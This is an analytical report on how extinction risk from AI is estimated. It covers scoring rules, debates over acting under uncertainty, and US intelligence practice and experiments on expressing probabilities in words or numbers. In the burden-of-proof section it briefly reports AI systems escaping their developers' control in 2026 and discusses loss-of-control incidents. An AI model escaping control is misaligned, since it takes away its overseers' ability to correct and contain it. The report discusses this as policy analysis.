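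The penalty for an extreme error depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is based on squared error. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and scores closer to zero are better. For example, a 20 percent forecast has a logarithmic score of ln 0.2 = −1.61 if the event happens and ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives an event no chance and it happens, the Brier penalty is 1, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

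The Brier and logarithmic scores barely penalize a forecaster for exaggerating a small risk once. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1 percent, and forecaster F says 0.1 percent while forecaster G says 1 percent. The event almost certainly won't happen, and if it doesn't, F's Brier penalty is 0.000001 and G's is 0.0001. Their logarithmic scores are −0.001 and −0.010. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that detecting G's exaggeration would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that such overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable".

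Those totals assume that F and G forecast different sets of events, in which case luck affects the comparison far more than F's advantage does. F might happen to get more questions with true probabilities near 50 percent, on which even a perfect forecaster scores badly. If ε is G's minimum of 0.01, F's average advantage is of the order of ε² on the logarithmic score and ε³ on the Brier score, while the effect of luck does not shrink with ε. The number of forecasts needed grows with the square of the ratio of luck to advantage, so it is roughly 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score.

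Forecasting tournaments can avoid this problem by asking everyone the same questions. The calculation below, which is original to this report and not from Narayanan and Kapoor, does so and otherwise keeps the assumptions of the thought experiment. F and G now give identical answers to 99 percent of the questions, so luck on those questions does not affect the difference between their scores. Their scores differ only on questions with a true probability p below ε. On the logarithmic score, F's expected advantage on such a question is p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)). The table gives the averages over all questions, omitting negligible terms.

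| Same questions for F and G | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question | ε²/4 | ε³/3 |
| Variance of the difference per question | ε²/4 | ε⁴/3 |
| Questions needed | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| Questions needed if all true probabilities are below 1% | about 1,080 | about 810 |

F has a 95 percent chance of leading once its expected total advantage is 1.645 times its standard deviation. The number of questions needed is therefore 1.645² × variance ÷ (average advantage)², which is about 10.8/ε² for the logarithmic score. If the organisers ask only about rare events, they leave out the 99 percent of questions that contribute nothing, and the number falls a hundredfold. The last row is rough because only about five of the 1,080 events would happen. Asking a thousand questions about rare events would be a large project, but organisers could carry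 it out, so "undetectable" is too strong.

Even so, passing this test would show only that F handles rare events well on the subjects tested, which might be earthquakes, coups and bank failures. Someone would still have to assume that the skill carries over to AI extinction, and the alien example shows why that is doubtful. The thought experiment also gives both forecasters perfect knowledge, apart from G's minimum. Real forecasters could misjudge AI because they misunderstand the technology, and no number of questions about earthquakes would reveal that.

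A thousand questions about AI would be more relevant, but their outcomes would be linked. If progress were slower than expected, hundreds of them might resolve the same way for the same reason, so they would provide much less evidence than a thousand independent questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation vastly overstates the difficulty, but their conclusion about track records still holds.

They also doubt that reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used, solves the problem. This method rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. It works if effort brings everyone closer to the truth and there is no easier way to guess what others will say. But there is little evidence about AI extinction to find, and the tournament's medians are now public, so participants in another tournament could start from them. Their estimates might then converge without becoming more accurate.

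### Selection bias and Pascal's wager

Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they do share one. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction, so people with a high p(doom) may be more likely to take up forecasting.

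These are plausible reasons to distrust an average, but they don't show how far off it is. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave much lower figures than the AI experts, although Narayanan and Kapoor suspect both groups of excessive worry. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some biases push estimates down, but they don't discuss them, on the grounds that advocates use high estimates to justify restrictions and so have to defend them. That may settle who should produce evidence, but it doesn't show that the true risk is lower than the estimates.

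Tokson makes the opposite mistake and treats expert opinion as firmer than it is. He writes that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more, but only 38 percent of the conference researchers surveyed in 2023 did.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules also inflate estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says zero and is wrong, so a forecaster who considers a wide range of estimates plausible has a reason to report a figure near the top of that range. But that figure may be the right one. Suppose a forecaster considers 0.01, 0.1 and 10 percent equally plausible. The middle value is 0.1 percent, while the average, which gives the best expected score, is about 3.4 percent. The average is the correct figure for a decision about expected harm, because most of the expected harm comes from the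 possibility that the risk is 10 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the greatest danger in using these probabilities to calculate expected harm. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, a 10 percent chance of a loss counts as a tenth of the loss. Some people count everyone who might have lived in the future as part of the loss from extinction, so even a minuscule probability outweighs every other public concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is rational however unlikely God's existence is, because the possible reward is infinite. They add that the calculation can have drastic implications even when it includes only people alive today. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people counts as 80 million expected deaths, which could justify stopping AI development.

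The comparison with Pascal's wager is a valid objection to arguments that rely on tiny probabilities and astronomical numbers of future people, but not to acting on a 1 percent estimate. An engineer who rejects a reactor component because it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing disastrously isn't making Pascal's wager, and a real 1 percent chance of losing everyone now alive would be a good reason for drastic measures. The objection to acting on the 1 percent estimate is the earlier argument about evidence, that nobody can show the figure is right.

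### Acting under uncertainty

If nobody knows the probability, it could be higher than the estimates as well as lower. Tokson therefore argues that governments shouldn't wait for better numbers. When a new technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, he recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of regulating AI is losing some of its benefits, while the worst outcome of not regulating it could be extinction.

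Maximin still relies on a probability, though it appears not to, because the word "nontrivial" sets a minimum likelihood. Without that minimum, the rule would also require governments to prepare for an alien invasion. The rule also gives no clear answer if both choices could end in catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions could make extinction more likely, and if that is even possible, extinction is the worst outcome with or without restrictions. Tokson's wider point that uncertainty alone doesn't justify inaction is sound, and it doesn't depend on maximin.

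Narayanan and Kapoor also support action, and favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, lists some of these policies, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report harmful incidents. They write that they "deemphasize probability forecasting" and have not tried to quantify probabilities.

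This approach has a gap because it tests policies only against the low end of the range. Fire insurance is a waste of money for a house that never burns down, yet many homeowners sensibly buy it. A safety rule that imposes a small burden if the risk is negligible but prevents a disaster if the risk is high would fail their test in the same way. They also cautiously recommend some policies that could do harm if the risk is high. They support releasing open models to promote competition, while conceding that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Choosing that policy means judging that superintelligence is unlikely enough, or far enough away, to accept the danger.

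### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI, because restrictions limit freedom. The burden could also fall on developers, just as drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before they may sell it. People who would die in an AI catastrophe never agreed to the risk, so those who create it arguably owe them a justification as well.

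In their 2026 essay on extraordinary intervention, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI companies often fall on the wrong party, since the harm comes from criminals who misuse the tools. This is a reasonable point about misuse, but it doesn't apply to an AI system that escapes its developer's control, which had happened at OpenAI and Anthropic by September 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and called for companies to be liable for what their AI agents do. According to *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (The News International, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor did not respond directly to Hubinger's 10 percent estimate.

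Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents that someone can sue over. It gives them much less reason to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, or a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. To prevent those disasters, a government would have to demand evidence of safety in advance.

Developers would then face the problem that forecasters face now. A company has no past cases, theory or relevant track record to show that its next system has less than a one in a million chance of causing extinction, just as Hubinger has none to show that the risk is above 10 percent. If neither side can prove its claim, AI development continues if critics carry the burden of proof and stops if developers do. Who should carry it depends on how a society weighs the freedom to build a technology against the safety of people who have no say in it, so better forecasting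 can't settle the question.

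## US intelligence: words in place of numbers

Governments often act on judgments that nobody can prove, many of them from intelligence analysts. An analyst may have to say whether a foreign leader will start a war before that leader has decided. American analysts have argued since the 1950s about whether to put such judgments in numbers, and for most of that time they have used words.

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies assessed the threat to Yugoslavia, whose communist government had broken with the Soviet Union. Their National Intelligence Estimate, a joint report for senior officials, concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, as Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that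 oversaw the estimates, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This shocked the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind. One had been thinking of a 20 percent chance, another of 80 percent, and the rest fell somewhere in between. They had all agreed to the same wording despite disagreeing about the risk. Kent himself thought an attack more likely than not, so doubt about the danger does not explain why he accepted the mild wording.

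### Kent's scale

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings of the words. They began with eleven phrases and gave each one odds, but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. So they started again from the numbers and kept five levels between certainty and impossibility:

| Kent's phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
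| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

On this scale, Kent's 65 percent would have been "probable" and his colleague's 20 percent "probably not", so the board would have noticed the disagreement before publishing.

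Kent kept the word "possible" for important events whose odds analysts could not estimate, and he banned modifying it with words such as "serious". The word would suit people who think nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from AI. But Kent found that officials rarely accepted "It is impossible to estimate". They replied that they needed a figure for their planning and would otherwise have to get it from people who knew less.

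The agencies never adopted the scale as a common standard. Some officials laughed at it, and others never found out what it was. The serious opposition came from colleagues whom Kent called "poets", unlike "mathematicians" such as himself. One of them accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. The poets liked phrases such as "may well" because the evidence was often too thin for "probably", and a looser phrase let them hint at the odds. They also argued, and Kent admitted, that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the words. But this is a better argument against defined words than against numbers, since someone who never looks at the glossary is more likely to misread "probable" than "75 percent".

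### Percentages at the Pentagon

In the 1970s, the demand for numbers came from readers of intelligence. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes repeated complaints from Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, and his staff about vague language and conclusions with no statement of uncertainty. General Samuel Wilson, who became head of the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1976, thought analysts should be able to use numbers if weather forecasters could.

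In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, began an experiment in which analysts put percentages on the judgments in some of their reports. They also added a letter from A to C to show their confidence in the source material. The agency surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages and said they increased their confidence in the agency's judgment, but few liked the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and began putting percentages on every major judgment in one of its main series of reports.

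The practice lasted until at least August 1977, and probably about two years longer. Marchio thinks it ended largely because its sponsors left, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Wilson's successor doubted that analysts could quantify uncertainty or that doing so would be useful. Demand may also have been weaker than the survey suggested, since only about one reader in six had replied. None of the 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed for an April 1977 study mentioned the experiments as an example to follow.

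Don Mathis, an analyst who worked on the reports, blamed poor training in some cases and a failure to record which judgments turned out to be right. Without such records, the agency couldn't know whether its judgments were well calibrated. The percentages had therefore raised readers' confidence before anyone could tell whether that confidence was justified, which is what opponents of numerical probabilities fear.

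Numerical probabilities remained rare in the most important intelligence documents. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, examined 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 16 used any numerical probability, even counting phrases like "close to even". The exceptions show that analysts could produce figures for political upheavals without close precedents. In 1990 they assigned rough probabilities to four scenarios for the Soviet crisis, and in 1994 they estimated a 70 percent chance that South Africa's election would take place on schedule.

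Using words in place of numbers loses the most information when the risk is small. Throughout the Cold War, the estimates described a Soviet attack on the United States or its allies as unlikely, but readers couldn't tell whether that meant 1 percent a year or 0.01 percent. Over 40 years, a constant risk of 1 percent a year adds up to a 33 percent chance of at least one attack, compared with 0.4 percent for a risk of 0.01 percent a year. A government would prepare very differently for those two risks.

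### Directive 203

In 2002 the agencies judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but did not say how likely this was. After the invasion of 2003, searchers found no such weapons. In 2005 a commission that investigated the failure called for routine ways of quantifying uncertainty. Soon afterwards the National Intelligence Council began to include in its estimates a page explaining its vocabulary. Early versions stated that "assigning precise numerical ratings to such judgments would imply more rigor" than the council intended.

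The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, eventually attached percentages to the words. It did so in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts have to choose one set of terms and are strongly encouraged not to mix them:

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
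| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The table would have prevented the confusion over Yugoslavia, but it is badly suited to unlikely disasters. A 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone, roughly the low end of Evan Hubinger's estimate, would be called "very unlikely" or "highly improbable". The experts' 3 percent in the 2022 forecasting tournament would be "remote", and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is below the scale. An official who reads that extinction is "highly improbable" could reasonably move on to the next item, but few would after reading "1 in 10". Kent noted in 1964 that a 30 percent chance of something important matters a great deal, but that calling it "improbable"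 makes it sound negligible.

Analysts may not use the scale much anyway. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only a tiny percentage followed it. The analyst had sat through debates about "likely" versus "very likely", thought seven levels were too many, and proposed four broader bands. Those would be easier to agree on but would tell the reader less. The seven bands were still the standard when the article appeared, during Tulsi Gabbard's time as director of national intelligence, which began in 2025. Amendments to the directive since 2015 have dealt with training and complaints about bias, not the percentages. The list of directives kept by FAS, an American scientists' group, shows changes to others in 2025 but none to this one.

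Directive 203 also requires analysts to separate likelihood from confidence and bars them from putting both in one sentence. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), based on information up to April 2019, found that the agencies still defined confidence differently and that the rule had not ended confusion between the two terms. Many reports seemed to default to "moderate" confidence. As an example of a combination that makes no sense, the paper describes an analyst who says that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow but has low confidence in this judgment. Near certainty needs strong evidence, whereas a probability near 50 percent can go with either high or low confidence.

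### The search for Osama bin Laden

In the spring of 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. The CIA had found it by following a man it believed had once been bin Laden's courier, but the occupant could also have been another terrorist, a drug dealer or some other rich recluse. The CIA had a strong norm against numerical probabilities. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, described it in NPR's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* as "a real injunction that no one should ever use numbers". He was surprised to learn that Obama's advisers had used numbers.

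The leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95 percent. Most people in the discussion said about 80 percent, and Michael Morell, the deputy director of intelligence, said 60. A "red team" assigned to look for weaknesses in the evidence said 40 percent, or 30 in some accounts. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

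*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) argues that the advisers should have combined their figures before presenting them. If one urn has 40 percent red marbles and another has 80 percent, someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60 percent chance of drawing red, the average of 40 and 80. In the same way, if the advisers' estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent are equally plausible, the right figure is their average, 69 percent. More credible estimates should get more weight. Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given the red team's figure less weight, for example, because the team had instructions to be sceptical.

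They think Obama may have leaned towards the low estimates out of caution, which they consider a mistake. A president worried about a failed raid should weigh the harm it would do rather than lower the probability that bin Laden is there. Otherwise caution would make good outcomes seem less likely and bad ones more likely, whatever the evidence.

The logic is right, but it probably would not have changed the decision. Suppose a successful raid has value B and a raid on the wrong house does harm C. If the probability of success is p, the raid is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. B has to be larger than C at 50 percent, but only larger than about 0.45 C at 69 percent. Obama ordered the raid while believing the probability was 50 percent, so an estimate of 69 percent would only have strengthened the case for it.

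Averaging also depends on everyone having seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start from a 5 percent chance of war. One discovers secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30 percent, while the other discovers unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40 percent. The average is 35 percent, but an analyst who knew about both would probably go above 40.

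A weighted average is much less helpful for AI, where the estimates are proportionally further apart. Any weighting of the four Abbottabad figures gives a result between 40 and 95 percent. In the 2023 study of disagreement about AI, the sceptics ended at 0.12 percent and the concerned participants at 20 percent. Equal weights would give about 10 percent, and giving the concerned group a tenth of the weight would give about 2 percent. The result depends largely on the weights, and the two groups disagree about whose estimates deserve more weight.

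Friedman and Zeckhauser's advice on confidence is more useful. They would replace "high" or "low" confidence with a statement of how much the estimate might change as new information arrives, which they call its responsiveness. They give hypothetical reports in which analysts put the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70 percent:

- In one, the analysts have run out of ways to learn more. In a month their estimate is equally likely to be 60, 70 or 80 percent.
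- In another, they have a 35 percent chance of confirming within the month that he is there and a 15 percent chance of ruling it out. Otherwise the estimate stays at 70 percent.

The probability today is the same in both reports, but waiting a month would be far more useful under the second. The president would have to weigh that benefit against the risk that bin Laden would notice the surveillance and flee. With a similar statement about AI, officials could judge whether a year of safety testing would be likely to change the estimate much.

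Friedman told NPR that he would have given the president a combined figure of 65 percent, added that individual estimates ran from 40 to 95 percent, and said that this was probably the best the agencies could do after nine months of tracking the compound. The interviewer replied that a president would immediately ask who had given the low figure. Friedman agreed and thought the president should ask.

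### Why analysts avoid numbers

False precision is the reason analysts give most often. Pollack's example was a 67 percent chance, which "sounds really precise" and makes it seem as if the analysts know what will happen. This is a good reason not to write "67 percent", but analysts could write "about two in three" or give a range. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, notes that numbers are the most commonly recommended alternative to words, and that they can be deliberately imprecise, such as 65 to 85 percent. Anyone who follows Directive 203 and writes "likely" has already placed the probability between 55 and 80 percent, so printing that range would claim no extra knowledge. The worry about false precision therefore can't fully explain why analysts leave the range out. (Whether figures actually mislead officials is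 a question for experiments.)

Habit probably explains some of the remaining resistance to numbers. According to Marchio, a CIA employee who took a course on statistical methods in the 1970s found no support back at the office for using them in political analysis. At the Defense Intelligence Agency, analysts began using percentages when their superiors wanted them to and eventually stopped after those superiors left, though nobody had shown that the percentages were inaccurate. Such a habit can change, but only if managers keep insisting on numbers.

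Vague words also make it easier to deny having been wrong. Kent admitted that he and his colleagues looked, consciously or not, for an expression that conveys a meaning but "absolves us completely of the responsibility". No attack on Yugoslavia came, but "serious possibility" would have looked reasonable either way. Kent's account is more credible than an outsider's suspicion because he was describing his own profession. It is still hard to know how common this motive is, because deliberate vagueness reads the same as honest uncertainty.

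Analysts may also fear being blamed for a reasonable forecast. Pollack pointed out that over a long enough period, events with a 5 percent chance do happen, and gave the American victory at Midway in 1942 as an example. Someone who had given that victory a 5 percent chance would not necessarily have been wrong, but might have had trouble convincing a superior of this.

Some ways of grading analysts reward them for overstating their certainty. Friedman and Zeckhauser criticise the common idea that an analyst should have a good "batting average". Suppose an analyst in 2012 thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, will stay in power that year. If a correct prediction scores one point, predicting that he will stay scores 0.6 on average. If analysts instead score the probability they gave to whatever happens, an honest 60–40 forecast averages only 0.6 × 0.6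 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while claiming to be certain that he will stay still averages 0.6. Under the Brier score, analysts do best on average by reporting the probability they actually believe.

ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". That instruction is harder to follow when analysts can be fired for their judgments. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, describes a campaign of firings and revoked security clearances from which analysts are learning to stay silent. *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* argues that when politicians use internal reviews of analysis in public disputes, analysts hedge and avoid judgments that might provoke a backlash. These pressures also affect judgments expressed in words, but a percentage is easier to quote against the analyst who gave it.

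Numbers can also protect analysts. A well-calibrated analyst can answer a critic of one forecast by showing their whole record, which is impossible if the forecasts used only phrases like "serious possibility".

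## Experiments on numbers and words in official decisions

Kenneth Pollack objected that "67 percent" makes analysts seem to know more than they do. If so, officials who receive a percentage should be quicker to act, more confident or less interested in further evidence than officials who receive a word. In *It Matters Whether Probabilities Are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2016) tested these predictions on 407 national security officials, most of them American officers at about the rank of colonel. They also tested a second objection, that analysts think in words and would judge less accurately if they had to use numbers.

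### Effects on decisions

The officials read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue in Syria, a drone strike in Yemen and support for security forces in Afghanistan. Some officials, chosen at random, read, for example, that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and the others read that there was a 65 percent chance. Each official then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported acting, how strongly they supported waiting for more information, and how confident they were. One group of 208 officials read all three proposals, and another of 199 read only the hostage rescue proposal. The researchers also recruited 1,458 members of the American public online.

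| Effect of numbers, in points on a seven-point scale | Support for acting | Support for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, three proposals | −0.14 | +0.32 |
| 199 officials, hostage rescue only | −0.81 | +0.97 |
| 1,458 members of the public, three proposals | −0.43 | +0.38 |

Numbers did not raise support for action in any group. The fall of 0.14 could easily be due to chance, but the other effects in the table are statistically significant. Numbers had no consistent effect on confidence, and they did not make good odds look better and bad odds look worse. These results contradict the prediction that percentages make officials reckless.

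It is less clear why numbers made people more cautious. Friedman and colleagues could not tell whether readers had thought harder about the risk or disliked basing a decision on a number. Alternatively, people who read "likely" may have imagined better odds than 65 percent. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) found that members of the public put "likely" at about 74 percent on average. In the hostage scenario, officials' support for a rescue rose by 0.8 points when the probability went up from 65 to 80 percent (or from "likely" to "very likely"). At that rate, reading "likely" as 74 percent would add about half a point of support, which is more than half the effect in the second group.

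In these scenarios, acting was the risky choice. People disagree about whether slowing AI down or carrying on is riskier, so we cannot predict from the experiment which policy officials would favour if given a 10 percent estimate.

### Effects on accuracy

Experiments gave more support to the second objection. Friedman and colleagues gave 208 officials and 1,561 members of the public 40 questions, most of them factual, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some people answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. To compare them, the researchers converted both kinds of answer to the same set of values. Officials who used numbers had Brier scores 13 percent worse than those who used words, and for the public the gap was 11 percent. The size of the gap depends on the conversion, and was only 6 percent for officials when the researchers used the bands in Directive 203.

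People who used numbers gave more extreme answers, and were more than three times as likely to choose a probability in the lowest band. This extra certainty accounted for an estimated 82 percent of the accuracy gap among the public, but only 19 percent among officials. Friedman and colleagues think the problem lies mainly with the least accurate participants, because the gap for officials fell to 6 percent when they left out the worst-scoring quarter. This is weak evidence, because people who used numbers scored worse on average, so leaving out low scorers removes more of them and narrows the gap whatever its cause.

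The published version, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017), suggests that training may correct the bias. Friedman's later study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), supports this with an analysis of more than 60,000 judgments by officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. It reports that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that when officials thought statements had a 90 percent chance of being true, only about 60 percent were. Using numbers made it possible to measure this overconfidence, but did not necessarily cause it.

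Professional analysts can do much better on their own subjects. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) graded 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts' internal drafts from 2005 to 2011 included a number beside each forecast, such as "very unlikely [1/10]". In 94 percent of cases, the forecast was on the correct side of 50 percent. The analysts' average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.074, while always forecasting the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.240.

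These analysts were underconfident. Events they considered likely happened more often than they had said, and unlikely ones less often. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their judgments to managers and sceptical officials, whereas people in academic studies usually answer anonymously. The analysts also chose which forecasts to make, which may have helped their scores. The main results exclude the roughly one-fifth of numerical forecasts that had no clear outcome, but including them raised the average score only to 0.090.

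An agency can measure the accuracy of its forecasts even if they express probabilities in words. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) converted 2,013 such forecasts to numbers and found them well calibrated, though somewhat underconfident. But most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

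The Canadian analysts resisted the numbers at first, fearing that percentages in particular would look like scientific measurements. Wintle and colleagues cite Alan Barnes, who ran the trial, as reporting that people got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgments. However, the unit removed the numbers from its finished reports, so the trial does not show how ministers would have reacted.

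### The cost of rounding

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether a few verbal bands are enough to capture the distinctions analysts can make between probabilities. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its verbal band, so that 60 percent, for example, became 67.5 percent, the midpoint of Directive 203's "likely". They then calculated how much this raised the Brier penalty on each of 380 questions. If the finer distinctions had been noise, rounding would not have raised the penalty and might have lowered it.

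| Scale used for rounding | Average rise in penalty, all forecasters | Average rise in penalty, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two bands, as implied by phrases like "we judge" | 31.4% | 562% |

Rounding forecasts to Directive 203's bands made most forecasters only slightly less accurate. Vaguer language lost much more accuracy, which suggests that getting analysts to use the official scale would matter more than replacing its words with percentages. Superforecasters lost more from rounding, though the average percentage increases in their penalties for inaccuracy exaggerate this, because those penalties were low to begin with and a few questions pushed up the averages. On the median question, Directive 203's bands raised their penalty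 by 1.7 percent and seven equal bands raised it by 10.2 percent. The lowest of the equal bands runs from 0 to 14 percent, so it turns a forecast of 1 percent into 7 percent.

Numeracy and education did little to explain who could make fine distinctions between probabilities, although Sherman Kent had divided his colleagues into poets and mathematicians. Practice, teamwork and an hour of training in probability were all associated with finer distinctions. Friedman and colleagues assigned the training and the teams at random, which makes it more likely that these two caused the improvement.

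This comparison is generous to words, because it assumes that readers know the official bands and take the midpoint. Real readers may do neither.

### How readers interpret the words

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30 percent chance of toppling Fidel Castro. In their written advice to President Kennedy, they gave the plan "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the advice expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and approved the invasion, which failed at the Bay of Pigs.

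Analysts don't share one vocabulary for uncertainty. Dhami describes a study in which 119 CIA analysts together listed 170 phrases they used to express it, although each analyst used only about eight. People generally prefer to express their own uncertainty in words, which feel more natural. The few replies to the Defense Intelligence Agency's 1976 survey suggested that readers may have different preferences.

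Agencies that want to keep the words can print the numerical range beside them. Wintle and colleagues tested this on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, who read sentences from US intelligence reports and gave the lowest, highest and most likely probability they thought the writers meant by each phrase. The researchers then measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official range in Directive 203. For example, a reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1–15 percent, when the official range is 5–20 percent. The two ranges share 10 points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53 percent.

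| How readers could see the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| No range given | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up when the cursor is over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Only about half of the people given a link or a pop-up used it even once. Directive 203's table is therefore of little use to readers who have to look for it. A range in brackets works much better and adds only a few characters. The experiment measured understanding, so it does not show whether seeing a range changed how much readers trusted the reports.

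Readers disagreed more about what "unlikely" and "very unlikely" meant than about "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for warnings about catastrophes, which usually need the negative phrases. The choice between positive and negative wording can also affect decisions. In an earlier experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would work as when told it was "quite uncertain" that it would. Other participants gave both phrases the same probability.

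The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, uses its own scale in its reports, where "very likely" means above 90 percent, "likely" above 66, "unlikely" below 33 and "very unlikely" below 10. These ranges overlap, so "likely" includes probabilities above 90 percent. In one study by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, which Wintle and colleagues summarise, readers put "likely" at 54 percent on average and "unlikely" at 44, a gap of 10 points between terms that the scale sets at least 33 points apart. In another study, readers' answers matched the panel's meaning 27 percent of the time when they had a link to the scale, and 40 percent when the range was in brackets. Readers' interpretations also varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change.

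### Scales based on readers' own usage

An organisation can also change the scale to fit its readers. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built scales from the meanings people already gave the phrases. Their best method used each person's lowest, highest and most likely value for a phrase. If someone says "unlikely" means 10 to 40 percent, and most likely 20, then 20 percent scores 1 for how well it fits the phrase, 30 percent scores 0.5, and 10 and 40 percent score 0. The researchers averaged these scores across people and set the boundary between two phrases at the probability where their average scores were equal.

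| Phrase | Climate panel's meaning | Range based on American readers |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 0–15% |

Ho and colleagues then tested the new scale on people in other countries. Among British readers, 50 percent of best estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with 27 percent for the panel's ranges. Among Australians, the figures were 45 and 25 percent. Part of the improvement comes from wider ranges at the ends of the scale, which estimates are more likely to fall inside. Wider ranges are also less precise, so a scientist using the new scale would describe both a 76 percent and a 99 percent chance as "very likely".

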